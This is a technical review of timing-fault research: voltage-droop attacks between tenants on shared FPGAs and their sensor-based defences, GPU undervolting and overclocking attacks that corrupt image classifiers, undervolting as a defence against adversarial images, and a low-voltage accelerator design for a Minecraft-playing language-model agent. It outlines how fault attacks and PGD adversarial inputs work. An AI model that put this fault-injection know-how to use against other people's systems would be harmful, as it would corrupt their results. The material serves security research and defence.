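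Keeping the attacker's circuits away from the victim's helps somewhat. When the design software was free to place the attacker's circuits around the victim's test circuits, errors appeared at supposedly safe clock speeds with about half of the attacker's circuits active. When the two designs were in separate regions, errors appeared with about three-quarters active. Giving each region its own power supply, as Fornt and colleagues did for the multiplying array on their chip, would be a more thorough solution. On an FPGA, only the manufacturer can do this, because all the programmable logic shares one supply network.

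According to Mahmoud, Lenders and Stojilović (2022), in *Electrical-Level Attacks on CPUs, FPGAs, and GPUs*, no cloud provider let several tenants share one FPGA in 2022, because of these risks. Commercial providers still did not support sharing in 2023. Even without sharing, a single customer's design can contain blocks from other companies, and a malicious block could attack the rest of the chip in the same way. Provelengios and colleagues knew of no case in which a supplier had done this.

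### Reacting to a droop in time

A provider that does share its chips could watch for droops and shut down the tenant responsible. The voltage sensors that manufacturers build into FPGAs take a reading only every few milliseconds, which is too slow to catch most attacks. Provelengios and colleagues built a network of faster sensors from the programmable logic of a Stratix 10. The network locates the source of a droop by comparing readings from different places and stops the clock in that region within 21 microseconds, soon enough to prevent the board from resetting.

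Nassar and colleagues found that realistic attacks needed at least 12 to 26 microseconds to crash a chip. Overwriting the attacker's region with a harmless design took 200 microseconds, too slow to prevent the crash. Their own method disables all activity in the region in 1.5 microseconds.

Preventing wrong results is much harder than preventing a crash, because a signal can be late within a single clock cycle. *Fault Recovery from Multi-Tenant FPGA Voltage Attacks* (Moini, Kansagara and colleagues) describes a circuit that protects the victim's calculation. It keeps the inputs from the last few cycles in a small buffer and holds back the results until a sensor has had time to react. If the sensor detects a voltage droop, the circuit stops within 15 nanoseconds, discards those results and recalculates them once the voltage has recovered. The table converts these response times into clock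 cycles at 540 MHz, the rated speed of the MobileNet-V1 accelerator.

| Response | Time | Cycles at 540 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the attacker's region | 200 µs | 108,000 |
| Locating the attacker and stopping its clock | 21 µs | about 11,300 |
| Disabling the attacker's region | 1.5 µs | 810 |
| Halting the victim's calculation | 15 ns | about 8 |

Moini and colleagues tested their method on an encryption circuit and a large adder, which produced no wrong results when the buffer was long enough and the alarm threshold strict enough. Under very frequent attacks, the adder completed about 30% fewer calculations. A neural network accelerator would need larger buffers, since it produces many more results per cycle. Building three copies of a circuit and taking a majority vote, the usual protection for critical systems, works poorly against droops because the same droop can slow all three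 copies.

Boutros and colleagues propose slowing the victim's clock instead. A few late-signal detectors spread over the victim's region would trigger the slowdown and use less than 1% of the chip's resources. The accelerator could then run 18% to 30% above its rated clock most of the time. They did not build this system, which would have to slow the clock before the voltage droop caused its first errors.

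### Sensors that drift with age

All these methods depend on sensors made of the same transistors as the circuits they protect. In *NonSense*, Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) ran an FPGA for 535 hours at 85 °C and 20% above its nominal voltage to speed up ageing. The reading of one type of delay sensor fell by 44%, with more than three-quarters of that change in the first 100 hours. Another type on the same chip drifted by 2.6%. Ageing slows the signal in such a sensor just as a voltage droop does, so an old sensor may raise false alarms. If the operator loosens the threshold too far to stop them, the sensor may miss real attacks.

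Temperature causes similar difficulties. When Cetin and colleagues heated a chip with 79 delay sensors, some became faster and others slower, so no single correction would work for all of them. Even a well-calibrated sensor may miss an attack, because a droop that is severe in the victim's circuits can be weak at a nearby sensor. Cetin and colleagues recommend testing the whole chain from sensor to completed response, since an alarm is useless if the response comes too late or depends on a clock that the attacker has stopped.

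A voltage sensor may not detect a clock glitch, because the supply voltage can stay steady. Some chips have monitors that raise an alarm when the clock stops, but these can miss a brief disturbance in a running clock. Ordoñez and Yang suggest adding a detector for late signals, which would respond to either kind of attack, and recalculating selected outputs of the last layer. Recalculation should expose a glitch that occurred only once, though it may not expose the repeatable errors of a steadily overclocked chip.

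To stop the attack on the argmax, the chip would have had to repeat the comparison and check that no other class scored higher than the chosen one. Recalculating the scores would not have helped, because they were already correct. The check takes one comparison per class, which is far less work than the millions of multiplications an image classifier needs for each image.

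## Undervolted and overclocked GPUs, as a target and as a defence

A tenant who attacks a neighbour on a shared FPGA has to build a circuit that wastes power. On a GPU, software can be enough, because the driver can change the clock and, on many cards, the voltage. Qiu, Sun and colleagues used these controls in *Lightning* (2021) to make image classifiers fail on three NVIDIA GPUs. In 2026, Omidi and colleagues lowered a GPU's voltage while it trained networks, and the trained networks were harder to fool with manipulated images. Both groups relied on arithmetic errors, but the errors probably differed greatly in size, and some in the second study may not have been timing errors.

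### How software sets a GPU's voltage and clock

On the cards Qiu and colleagues describe, the driver controls both voltage and clock frequency. A voltage controller converts the computer's supply to the lower voltage the GPU needs, and a circuit called a phase-locked loop multiplies a reference signal of 27 or 100 MHz to well over 1,000 MHz. In ordinary use, DVFS raises voltage and frequency together when the GPU has a lot of work and lowers them when it has little.

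Timing can fail even when the voltage and clock frequency are each within their permitted range. Suppose a GPU accepts any clock frequency up to 2,000 MHz and any voltage from 0.7 to 0.9 V, but needs the full 0.9 V to run at 2,000 MHz. A program that controls both could set 2,000 MHz at 0.7 V. The logic might take 40% longer at 0.7 V than at 0.9 V, so a signal that just fits into the 0.5 ns clock period at 0.9 V would arrive 0.2 ns late. Only a check on the combination of voltage and frequency would prevent this. Qiu and colleagues add that such a combination is harder to notice than a voltage outside the normal range.

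### A dishonest cloud host

A customer who rents a GPU in the cloud usually works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on the provider's hardware under the control of a program called the hypervisor. A hypervisor can normally read everything its guests keep in memory. Several designs for secure clouds take this ability away, so that a guest's network and data stay secret even from a dishonest provider or from an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. The host still manages the hardware, including the GPU's power settings. Qiu and colleagues wanted to know whether those settings were enough to spoil a guest's results. (A host with access to the guest's memory would not need timing errors, since it could simply change the network's weights.)

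They imitated such a cloud on ordinary computers with three consumer GPUs, the GeForce MX230, GTX 1050 and GTX 1650. The classifiers ran in separate containers, which stood in for virtual machines, behind a layer that encrypted their communication with the host. A program on the host briefly changed the GPU's voltage and clock while a classifier was running, then restored the normal settings.

Random faults barely reduced the classifiers' accuracy, but accuracy collapsed when Qiu and colleagues aimed the faults at the most sensitive parts of the calculation. The table gives their results for the GTX 1650, the only GPU for which they report both kinds of test, with losses in percentage points.

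| Network | Images | Normal accuracy | Loss from random faults | Loss from faults aimed at the same targets for every image | Loss from faults aimed at targets chosen for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | Handwritten digits | 98.2% | 4.2 | 71.9 | 78.3 |
| AlexNet | Handwritten digits | 98.7% | 1.9 | 64.7 | 72.4 |
| ResNet-18 | Small photographs in ten classes | 97.6% | 3.5 | 61.6 | 66.5 |
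| MobileNet | Portraits of 15 people | 98.8% | 6.8 | 63.0 | 72.7 |

Across all three GPUs, and including the tests of ResNet-18 on digits, accuracy fell by an average of 61.3 points with the same targets for every image and 67.7 points with targets chosen for each image. The headline figure of 64.5 points is the mean of these two averages.

Qiu and colleagues also tried to force a particular wrong answer. On LeNet-5, they got the digit they wanted in 67.9% of attempts. Zero was the hardest to force, at about 57%, perhaps because it looks the least like the other digits. Altering the input image succeeds about 98% of the time, but requires access to the image.

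### Why aimed faults do so much more harm

Most of a classifier's intermediate values have little influence on its output, because ReLU and pooling discard some errors and later sums dilute others. A few have a great deal of influence. If these make up one in every 1,000, twenty faults in random places would hit at least one of them only about 2% of the time, while an attacker who knows where they are may need only one fault. Ordoñez and Yang saw the same contrast with clock glitches on FPGAs, where one glitch near the final scores did more damage than any earlier glitch.

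Qiu and colleagues do not give the number of faults in the random tests. If those tests caused fewer faults than the aimed ones, that difference could explain part of the gap in the table, and the comparison exaggerates the value of aiming.

A GPU's voltage and clock settings apply to thousands of arithmetic units at once, so the host can choose when faults occur but has little control over which unit or which bit fails. Faults did more damage in software simulations, where every fault hit its target, than on the real cards. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to imprecise timing and position.

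It is a little surprising that the real attack worked so well, because the voltage regulator that Ben Ahmed and colleagues controlled on an FPGA board needed 2.3 ms for a large change, and a modern GPU can classify a small image of a digit in about a millisecond or less. Repeating the experiment on other cards would help show how precisely software can place a fault.

### What the attacker has to know

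Qiu and colleagues used the victim's network to find the sensitive numbers, and ran it on the GPU beforehand to learn when each part of the calculation takes place. The attack as tested therefore requires a copy of the network, which contradicts their threat model, under which the attacker cannot see the network's weights or structure.

A host may well have a copy of the guest's network. Many companies run networks whose weights anybody can download, and a host that guesses which one a guest is using could practise the attack on the same type of GPU. A host might also steal the network. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, describes researchers who reconstructed complete networks by recording the unencrypted traffic between a computer and its GPU. Others worked out only the layer structure, for instance from a GPU's power cable,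 which would probably not be enough to tell which numbers are sensitive.

The attacker does not need to know the guest's input. Faults aimed at the same targets for every image were nearly as harmful as faults tailored to each image, so the attacker would need to prepare only once.

The networks and images in *Lightning* are all small by current standards. LeNet-5 dates from the 1990s, and the set of portraits contains only 165 pictures. A network with billions of weights has many more places where a fault could occur without affecting the output, but it also runs for longer, which gives the host more time to induce faults. These results don't show which effect matters more.

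### Earlier overdrive attacks

Sabbagh and colleagues attacked a GPU through its power settings a year before *Lightning*. They called the method overdrive and used the name again in *Overdrive Fault Attacks on GPUs* (Sabbagh, Fei and Kaeli, 2021). According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, their first target was an AMD GPU encrypting data with AES, the most widely used encryption standard. An attacker can work out an AES key by comparing faulty outputs with correct ones, and the group recovered the key in 15 minutes.

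They later used overdrive to make an image classifier give wrong answers. This was harder than with AES, and they had to improve the timing of the faults and analyse how faults turn into silent data corruption. It was harder because a classifier learns to give the same answer for many slightly different images, which also makes it insensitive to many errors in its own arithmetic. AES is designed so that changing one bit scrambles the whole output, so nearly every fault shows up there.

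### What current drivers allow

NVIDIA's *Device Commands*, part of the documentation for its GPU management software, lists commands that keep the clock within a chosen range, shift the clock by an offset, or limit the card's total power. None of them sets the voltage directly. The offset comes closest because it changes the frequency at which the GPU runs for a given voltage. A large enough increase would make signals arrive late, as undervolting does.

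Changing these settings generally requires administrator rights, but an administrator can open some of the restricted commands to other users. For data centres, NVIDIA offers ready-made power profiles that adjust the clocks, the power limit and other settings together, partly because customers often lack the access to tune each one.

These restrictions protect guests from one another but do little against the attacker in *Lightning*, who is the host and has administrator rights. Only a hardware limit would stop that attacker. Qiu and colleagues propose a fixed table of safe voltage and frequency pairs that the GPU enforces whatever the driver requests. They warn that this would be expensive and that the manufacturer would have to ensure every pair is safe under all working conditions. Their results for the MX230 suggest that even a partial limit helps somewhat. That card offers a much narrower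 range of voltages and frequencies, and its classifiers kept about ten percentage points more accuracy than those on the other two cards, though they still lost most of their accuracy.

After researchers used low voltages to break into SGX, a protected area for secret calculations in Intel processors, Intel added a setting that disables software control of voltage. A remote customer can check that the setting is active before sending any data. The survey suggests doing the same for GPUs.

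The survey leaves open whether changes in voltage and clock could do real damage on NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU with built-in support for confidential computing, because NVIDIA's description of the chip gave too little detail about its power management. There seems to be no published test of *Lightning* on a data-centre GPU, so the experiments show only what was possible on three consumer cards in 2021. Attackers with physical access are harder to exclude. Researchers have taken control of a processor's voltage by sending false messages to its regulator on a computer's main board, and the survey recommends investigating whether graphics cards have the same weakness.

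### Training on an undervolted GPU

Omidi and colleagues wanted errors for a different reason. Random disturbance during training can make a network less dependent on fragile details of its input, and software often adds such disturbance on purpose. They hoped undervolting would supply it without extra work and also save energy.

The experiments used one NVIDIA RTX 3090 and three image classifiers, LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3. Each network trained from start to finish at the lowest voltage the card could reliably sustain, with the clock held at 1,980 MHz. For LeNet and MobileNetV3, lowering the voltage from 1.031 V to 0.806 V cut power by 38.8%. VGG-6 needed 0.837 V, which cut power by 33.9%.

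The $V^2$ rule predicts savings of 38.9% and 34.1%. The reported savings are so close to these figures that they may have been calculated rather than measured, or may cover only the GPU chip. A whole card would probably save a smaller share of its power, because its memory and fans also use power and do not run at the chip's voltage.

To see what kind of errors the low voltage caused, Omidi and colleagues multiplied two arrays of numbers a billion times, at the nominal voltage and at the lowest stable one, and compared the results bit by bit. The numbers were in 32-bit floating-point format, which works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 bits give the mantissa, which holds the digits. The value is

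$$(-1)^{s} \times 1.m \times 2^{\,e-127}$$

where $s$ is the sign bit, $m$ the mantissa and $e$ the exponent. Which bit flips makes an enormous difference, as the number 0.75 shows:

| Flipped bit | 0.75 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | about 0.75000006 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 2.6 × 10³⁸ |

Nearly all the bit flips that Omidi and colleagues found were in the mantissa, mostly in its low-order bits. A trained network had almost the same accuracy at both voltages, as one would expect from such small errors.

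By contrast, random faults on the GTX 1650 lowered the accuracy of Qiu and colleagues' classifiers by two to seven points. The results probably differ because Omidi and colleagues stopped at the last voltage where the card ran stably, while Qiu and colleagues deliberately went beyond the safe settings for short periods. Errors in the control circuits may crash a card held permanently at a low voltage before serious arithmetic errors become common. Rinkinen and colleagues saved energy on an AMD GPU without losing accuracy, which suggests that a GPU can run well below its normal voltage before errors affect its results.

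### Adversarial inputs and the results

An adversarial input is one that somebody has changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make a classifier label it a speed-limit sign, though a driver would still see a stop sign. In the usual definition, an attacker may change the original image $x$ by no more than a noise budget $\epsilon$, often the largest change allowed to any single pixel, and succeeds if the predicted class changes.

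Omidi and colleagues tested their networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for making such images. It assumes that the attacker knows the whole network. At each step, the attacker calculates in which direction to change every pixel so that the network's error grows, and takes a small step in that direction:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

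Here $L$ measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer $y$, $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient with respect to the pixels, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ returns any pixel that has exceeded the budget to the edge of the budget. With a step size of 0.007 and a budget of 0.03, a pixel that starts at 0.50 and moves up at every step would reach 0.535 after five steps, so $\Pi$ would return it to 0.53.

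Omidi and colleagues ran 100 steps and increased the budget until accuracy was close to zero. The networks from the undervolted GPU were more accurate than the normally trained ones at every budget where either had nonzero accuracy, and the gap widened as the budget grew. The gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the largest network. Omidi and colleagues think its many layers absorbed more of the small errors.

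They then repeated the comparison with adversarial training, in which a network learns from new PGD images made at every training step. This is one of the strongest known defences, but making the images takes a lot of computation. Undervolting improved these networks further, mainly at medium and large budgets.

### Undervolting while the network is in use

Others had tried undervolting as a defence, but at inference, when a trained network is in use. *Using Undervolting as an On-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2021) did this with an FPGA. Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh, in *SecureVolt* (2023), used ordinary processors. The idea is that if the network's arithmetic changes slightly on every run, an attacker cannot calculate exactly which change to the image will fool it.

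Islam and colleagues first lowered the voltage of an Intel laptop processor and repeated the same integer multiplications. The wrong bits varied from run to run, and the same pair of numbers sometimes gave the correct product. The lowest eight bits of the products were never wrong, and additions and logical operations produced no errors. In Chamberlin's experiment, the same inputs usually failed in the same way. The Intel results probably varied more because conditions on a laptop running an operating system are much less steady.

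The researchers then simulated the defence in software by adding random faults to the multiplications of five trained classifiers, and attacked the modified classifiers. A fault rate of one in 100,000 worked best against the version of PGD that limits the change to each pixel.

| Network | Images | Accuracy without faults or attack | Accuracy with faults, no attack | Accuracy with faults, under PGD |
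|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | Handwritten digits | 98.7% | 96.1% | about 93% |
| AlexNet | Photographs, 10 classes | 87.5% | 84.8% | about 83% |
| ResNet-18 | Photographs, 100 classes | 71.0% | 69.8% | about 69% |
| ResNet-50 | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 80.7% | 77.7% | about 77% |
| VGG-16 | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 71.5% | 70.1% | about 70% |

Without faults, the same kinds of attack reduced most of these networks to about 10% accuracy or less. The defence lowered accuracy on normal images by between one and three points. With one fault per 1,000 multiplications, however, accuracy on normal images fell below 30% for all five networks.

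SecureVolt and the undervolted training depend on almost opposite assumptions about the errors. SecureVolt needs faults large enough to affect an answer, and Islam and colleagues note that it fails for networks that work with values close to zero, because the lowest bits never flip. In the undervolted training, Omidi and colleagues found flips mainly in low-value bits and no noticeable effect on answers. Evidence for one defence is therefore not evidence for the other, even though Khasawneh and Alouani worked on both.

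### Attackers who average over the randomness

PGD needs a reliable gradient, and random faults make the gradient noisy. An attacker who knows this can cancel most of the noise by running the network many times on the same image and averaging the gradients. Omidi and colleagues list this technique, called expectation over transformation, among the known limits of randomised defences. Islam and colleagues argue that their moving target is very hard to attack even for someone who knows the defence, but they describe no test with averaged gradients.

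Two of their own results suggest that such a test is needed. First, accuracy under PGD was almost the same as without any attack. That is more than one would expect from a defence that strengthens the network itself, since a sufficiently large change to an image should still fool it. Second, the networks often resisted attackers who knew everything about them better than attackers who could see only their outputs, although extra knowledge should never make an attacker weaker. Islam and colleagues call this counter-intuitive and attribute it to noise in the gradient, which only the fully informed attacker uses. If they are right, averaging out the noise could remove much of the protection.

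Islam and colleagues also made adversarial images on networks without faults and then tested them on the faulty versions, so this result does not depend on noisy gradients. AlexNet classified 17% of the PGD images correctly without faults and 70% with one fault per 100,000 multiplications. A small disturbance seems to be enough to restore the correct class for many adversarial images. The faults would therefore help against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

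Keeping a real chip at the right fault rate would be difficult. On the laptop processor, lowering the voltage by 8 mV raised the error rate from about one in a billion multiplications to one in 100,000, and the last tenfold increase took only 3 mV. In the simulations, AlexNet kept 81% accuracy at one fault in 100,000 against an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the network, but only 15% at a tenth of that fault rate and 25% at ten times that rate. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that every device needs its own calibration and that the voltage must be adjusted as the temperature changes.

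### Did the low voltage make the trained networks robust?

Omidi and colleagues run their networks at the nominal voltage after training, so the networks give the same answer every time and an attack doesn't need to average over repeated runs. PGD gets a noise-free gradient and is a fair test. However, it is unclear whether undervolting caused the improvement.

Floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. In the 32-bit format, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because the format cannot hold all eight digits of 99,999,999 and rounds it to 100,000,000. A GPU divides long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and some training routines add the pieces in whatever order the threads finish. Two runs with the same settings can therefore differ in the lowest mantissa bits without any hardware fault. Occasionally the exponent differs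 too, when a result lies just below a power of two in one run and reaches it in the other. Omidi and colleagues attribute this same pattern to undervolting.

Omidi and colleagues do not describe the obvious control, which is to run the multiplication test twice at the nominal voltage and count the differences. If they multiplied the arrays element by element, the results at the nominal voltage should have been identical, and the flips are good evidence of real faults. The evidence would be weaker for matrix multiplication, which involves sums.

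The same uncertainty affects the training results. Omidi and colleagues gave each pair of networks the same starting weights and random seed, which determines the random choices during training. However, tiny differences in arithmetic grow over thousands of training steps, so two runs at the same voltage could also produce networks that differ in robustness. Omidi and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars to show how large such differences are.

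The results cover three networks under two kinds of training, and undervolting did better in all six comparisons. If the voltage had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, this would happen about once in 64 tries. That is suggestive, though a few more runs per network would be far more convincing.

The proposed mechanism is harder to accept. Omidi and colleagues argue that errors too small to change an answer add up over millions of training steps. But many networks now train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with seven mantissa bits, where rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. That is more than 30,000 times the effect of flipping the lowest bit in the 32-bit format. If tiny errors make networks robust, training in bfloat16 should help much more, unless the benefit depends on the errors being random. The researchers could test this by adding random errors of the same size and frequency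 in software, at the nominal voltage.

Omidi and colleagues call their work a first step and plan to test larger networks, but the smaller gain for MobileNetV3 is discouraging. Other cards may behave differently, because process variation changes both the lowest stable voltage and the errors that appear there. The energy saving is more certain, because it requires only that training finishes and the network is as accurate as usual, whether or not the low voltage causes errors.

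## A language-model agent run on a low-voltage accelerator (CREATE)

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per image, an agent makes thousands of decisions in a row. It can often recover from a bad decision caused by a timing error, but the extra steps use energy, so lowering the voltage may save nothing. Xie and colleagues studied this trade-off with JARVIS-1, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. They then designed CREATE, a set of changes to the chip, the networks and the voltage control for battery-powered robots.

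JARVIS-1 consists of two neural networks, a planner and a controller. The planner, a large language model with 7.9 billion parameters, breaks a task such as obtaining an iron sword into 5 to 20 subtasks, such as mining logs or crafting a stone pickaxe. The controller, which has only 61 million parameters, chooses an action at each step based on the game's image. A subtask usually takes hundreds of steps. If it is unfinished after 600, the planner makes a new plan. A task not completed within 12,000 steps in total counts as failed.

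### From voltage to flipped bits

Xie and colleagues designed, but did not fabricate, a systolic array of 128 × 128 MAC units in a commercial 22-nanometre process, with a nominal voltage of 0.9 V and a 500 MHz clock. They used timing analysis and circuit simulation to find the probability that each bit of a result is late at each voltage. They then ran the networks in ordinary software and randomly flipped bits in the finished matrix products with those probabilities. To measure the networks' own tolerance of errors, they used a simpler model in which every bit is equally likely to flip.

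The bit error rate here refers to finished sums, so it is much higher than the error rate of single MAC operations. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *READ*, estimate the relation for a sum of $N$ products as

$$BER = 1-(1-TER)^N$$

where $TER$ is the timing error rate for the bit in question. With 4,096 products per sum, a bit error rate of 10⁻⁷ allows only about one late operation in 41 billion for that bit. The array performs that many operations in 2.5 million clock cycles, or 5 ms.

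Because the game is partly random, Xie and colleagues repeated each trial at least 100 times. If 90 of 100 trials succeed, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points. The experiments can therefore detect large differences but may miss a drop of a few points in the success rate.

### A fragile planner and a tolerant controller

In their summary, Xie and colleagues say that both networks tolerate bit error rates up to about 10⁻⁷, and that the controller tolerates much higher rates, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³. In their detailed results, however, injecting errors only into the planner made the success rate plunge at a bit error rate near 2 × 10⁻⁸, below the 10⁻⁷ in their summary. With errors only in the controller, the success rate dropped noticeably at around 10⁻⁴, a bit error rate 5,000 times as high.

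The planner's limit, an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸, corresponds to roughly 500 flipped bits per plan rather than a single flip, because the published layer sizes imply that each plan takes at least a billion 24-bit sums.

Mistakes also affect the two networks differently. The planner runs once and then guides hundreds of steps, so one nonsensical instruction can misdirect the agent for a long time. The controller can correct a mistake at the next step, and several actions are often equally good. Its tolerance for errors depends on the subtask. Success in mining logs or stone fell abruptly above an error rate of 10⁻⁴, because the agent has to strike the same block several times in sequence. Success declined gradually in subtasks that involve animals, which move unpredictably anyway. Errors also did less harm while the agent was looking for a tree than while it was chopping one down.

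### How one wrong number disturbs thousands of others

Most of the planner's fragility comes from a step called normalization. Between its layers, a language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in this planner. Normalization rescales the list so that its overall size stays constant. In the common version, RMSNorm, the model divides each number by the root mean square of the whole list:

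$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j^2}}$$

The denominator depends on every input, so one wrong input changes all 4,096 outputs.

In large language models, a few of these numbers are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that these few almost determine the denominator by themselves. They also occur in newer models such as Qwen3-4B, where *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one early layer.

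Suppose one of the 4,096 numbers is 640, the others are all 1 or −1, and a timing error changes one of the smaller numbers.

| Case | Root mean square | An ordinary 1 becomes | The 640 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 10.05 | 0.100 | 63.7 |
| An ordinary number turns into 640 | 14.2 | 0.071 | 45.1 |
| An ordinary number turns into 64,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.64 |

In the last case, the next layer receives one huge wrong number and almost nothing else. Xie and colleagues show a real example from the planner, where a single error raised the mean of a list from 5.36 to 9.93. In their example from the controller, whose numbers are more even, an error raised the standard deviation only from 7.05 to 7.21. The two examples use different measures, so they are only roughly comparable.

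Injecting errors into one type of layer at a time gives better evidence. The output layer of the attention mechanism (O) and the last layer of each feed-forward block (Down) were much more sensitive than the other types. Normalization follows both. *ReaLM*, an earlier study from the same laboratory, found the same pattern in other language models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped single bits in three language models and also found Down to be the most error-prone part of the block they examined. Errors there lowered one model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84.0% to 76.8%. However, they attribute Down's fragility to its shape. It compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one, which they think concentrates errors instead of diluting them. The O layer keeps the list the same length but is also followed by normalization, and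 in *ReaLM* it was about as fragile as Down. This favours normalization over shape as the main cause.

### Clearing impossible results

The simplest part of CREATE is a range check at the bottom of the array. Correct sums rarely use the high-order bits. The chip converts each sum back to 8 bits anyway, using a scaling factor fixed in advance, so any sum beyond 127 times that factor is suspicious. A comparator detects such a sum, and a multiplexer replaces it with zero.

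Suppose the limit is 50,000. If a late carry turns a sum of 1,000 into 1,049,576, the chip stores 0 instead, reducing the error from more than a million to 1,000. A flip in bit 15 would turn the 1,000 into 33,768, which is under the limit, so the check would miss it. Unlike TE-Drop, the check does not have to detect late signals, and it adds only 0.08% to the area and 0.10% to the power.

With a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵ in the planner, clearing raised the success rate from 0% to 85% for making a wooden pickaxe and from 0% to 83% for a stone one. With a rate of 5 × 10⁻³ in the controller, clearing raised success by up to 73 percentage points for the wooden pickaxe and up to 48 for the stone one, and roughly halved the number of steps.

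Replacing an out-of-range number with zero can itself cause errors. If an error pushes the 640 in the example out of range and the chip clears it, the root mean square drops from about 10 to 1, and every ordinary number comes out ten times too large. Wen, Xie and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory, criticise range-based clearing for discarding too much information. Their design for image generators, *DRIFT*, replaces a badly wrong number with the corresponding one from an earlier step, which is possible because an image generator refines its picture over many similar steps. They report average energy savings of 36% in simulation. A language model has no earlier version of the same numbers to use as replacements.

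### Rotating the weights

To make the planner less dependent on a few large numbers, Xie and colleagues spread them over the whole list. They multiply the list by a Hadamard matrix, which they build up from the two-dimensional case:

$$H_2=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

This turns the pair (640, 0) into about (453, 453). Repeating the pattern over all 4,096 positions spreads the 640 across them, contributing 10 or −10 to each. The ordinary numbers add a little to each, so nearly all the results are below 14 in magnitude. The root mean square stays at 10.05 because a rotation doesn't change the length of a vector.

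The rotation adds no work for the chip because the designer builds it into the weights before loading the model. If a layer computes $XW$, the designer replaces its weights $W$ with $WH$, so the layer outputs the rotated result $XWH$. The designer also multiplies the next layer's weights by the transpose of $H$, which undoes the rotation. Without errors, the model's output is the same apart from rounding.

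Rotation alone improved success in the two pickaxe tasks by 43% and 40% at a bit error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Rotation and clearing together kept success in the stone task at 85.6% at a rate of 10⁻², compared with about 90% at much lower rates. At 10⁻², more than a fifth of all 24-bit sums contain at least one wrong bit.

Xie and colleagues attribute part of this combined effect to the narrower range of the rotated numbers. In the example, the limit for clearing could drop from 640 to about 14, which would let far fewer errors through. Clearing would also become safer, since no single number would matter much. The large numbers probably do much of their harm by widening the range that the chip has to accept. An error of a given size would distort a list without large numbers even more, because its root mean square is smaller. But the narrower range does not fully explain why rotation also helped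 without clearing.

### A voltage for each step

The controller gets a different remedy. When the agent wanders about looking for trees, the controller gives many actions similar scores. When it is chopping, one action stands out. Xie and colleagues measure this difference by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i z_i \log z_i$$

$z_i$ can be read as the probability of action $i$. Four equally likely actions have an entropy of 1.39 (with natural logarithms), while probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 0.17. When entropy is high, a wrong action probably matters little, so the chip can lower the voltage.

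The chip needs an entropy estimate before it runs the controller, so a third network predicts the entropy from the image and the current subtask. It has 55,000 parameters, needs about 0.04% as much computation as the controller, and always runs at 0.9 V. Its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the actual entropy. Every five steps, a regulator on the chip uses the latest prediction to set the voltage between 0.6 and 0.9 V. The largest voltage change takes 540 nanoseconds, while one controller step takes almost a millisecond. Adjusting the voltage only every 10 or 20 steps reduced the agent's success rate.

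On its own, the method lowered the effective voltage (the constant voltage that would use the same energy) by 7.3% without reducing success. When clearing was also active, the reduction compared with a constant voltage was 11.2% for the wooden task and 13.2% for the stone task.

Entropy measures how uncertain the controller is, which is different from how much a correct action matters at that step. If a robot were unsure what to do near a staircase, its controller's entropy would be high, and the chip would lower its voltage when a wrong move is dangerous. The Minecraft tasks do not show how often this would happen on a real robot.

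### Energy per finished task

The energy for a task is the energy per step multiplied by the number of steps. By the $V^2$ rule, computing at 0.75 V takes 69% of the energy needed at 0.9 V. If mistakes make the agent take 44% more steps, the whole saving is lost, and if the agent never finishes, all the energy it used is wasted. Xie and colleagues therefore counted failed tasks at their full length. The table gives success rates at 0.75 V and energy savings at the lowest voltage at which each version still worked normally. All figures are averages over eight Minecraft tasks.

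| Version | Success at 0.75 V, relative to error-free operation | Computing energy saved | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | close to 0% | – | – |
| Clearing | 71% | 11.1% | 11.1 points |
| Clearing and rotation | 97% | 29.9% | 18.8 points |
| Clearing, rotation and variable voltage | about the same | 40.6% | 10.7 points |

The 18.8 points of savings attributed to rotation are surprisingly high, because rotation changes only the planner. One plan takes about as many operations as 52 controller steps, and a subtask lasts hundreds of steps, so the controller should use most of the energy. This may be because the planner and controller shared a voltage in the versions without variable voltage. The fragile planner would then have kept the controller's voltage high until rotation removed that limit. The 40.6% total is more plausible than its breakdown, since it is close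 to the savings for the controller alone.

Xie and colleagues also applied the methods to four other robot networks, two planners and two controllers, and saved on average 50.7% of the computing energy for the planners and 39.3% for the controllers. The savings for the whole chip are smaller because memory also uses energy. Computing uses 62% to 67% of the chip's energy in the planners and 78% to 79% in the controllers, whose weights fit into the chip's own memory. Across the six networks, including JARVIS-1's two, the chip-level savings are 29.5% to 37.3%. The upper end may be slightly too high, because a 39.3% saving on 79% of the energy is 31%, but the chip-level figures for the two controllers are 34.1% and 37.3%. Xie and colleagues estimate that a robot's battery, which also powers its motors, would last 15% to 30% longer.

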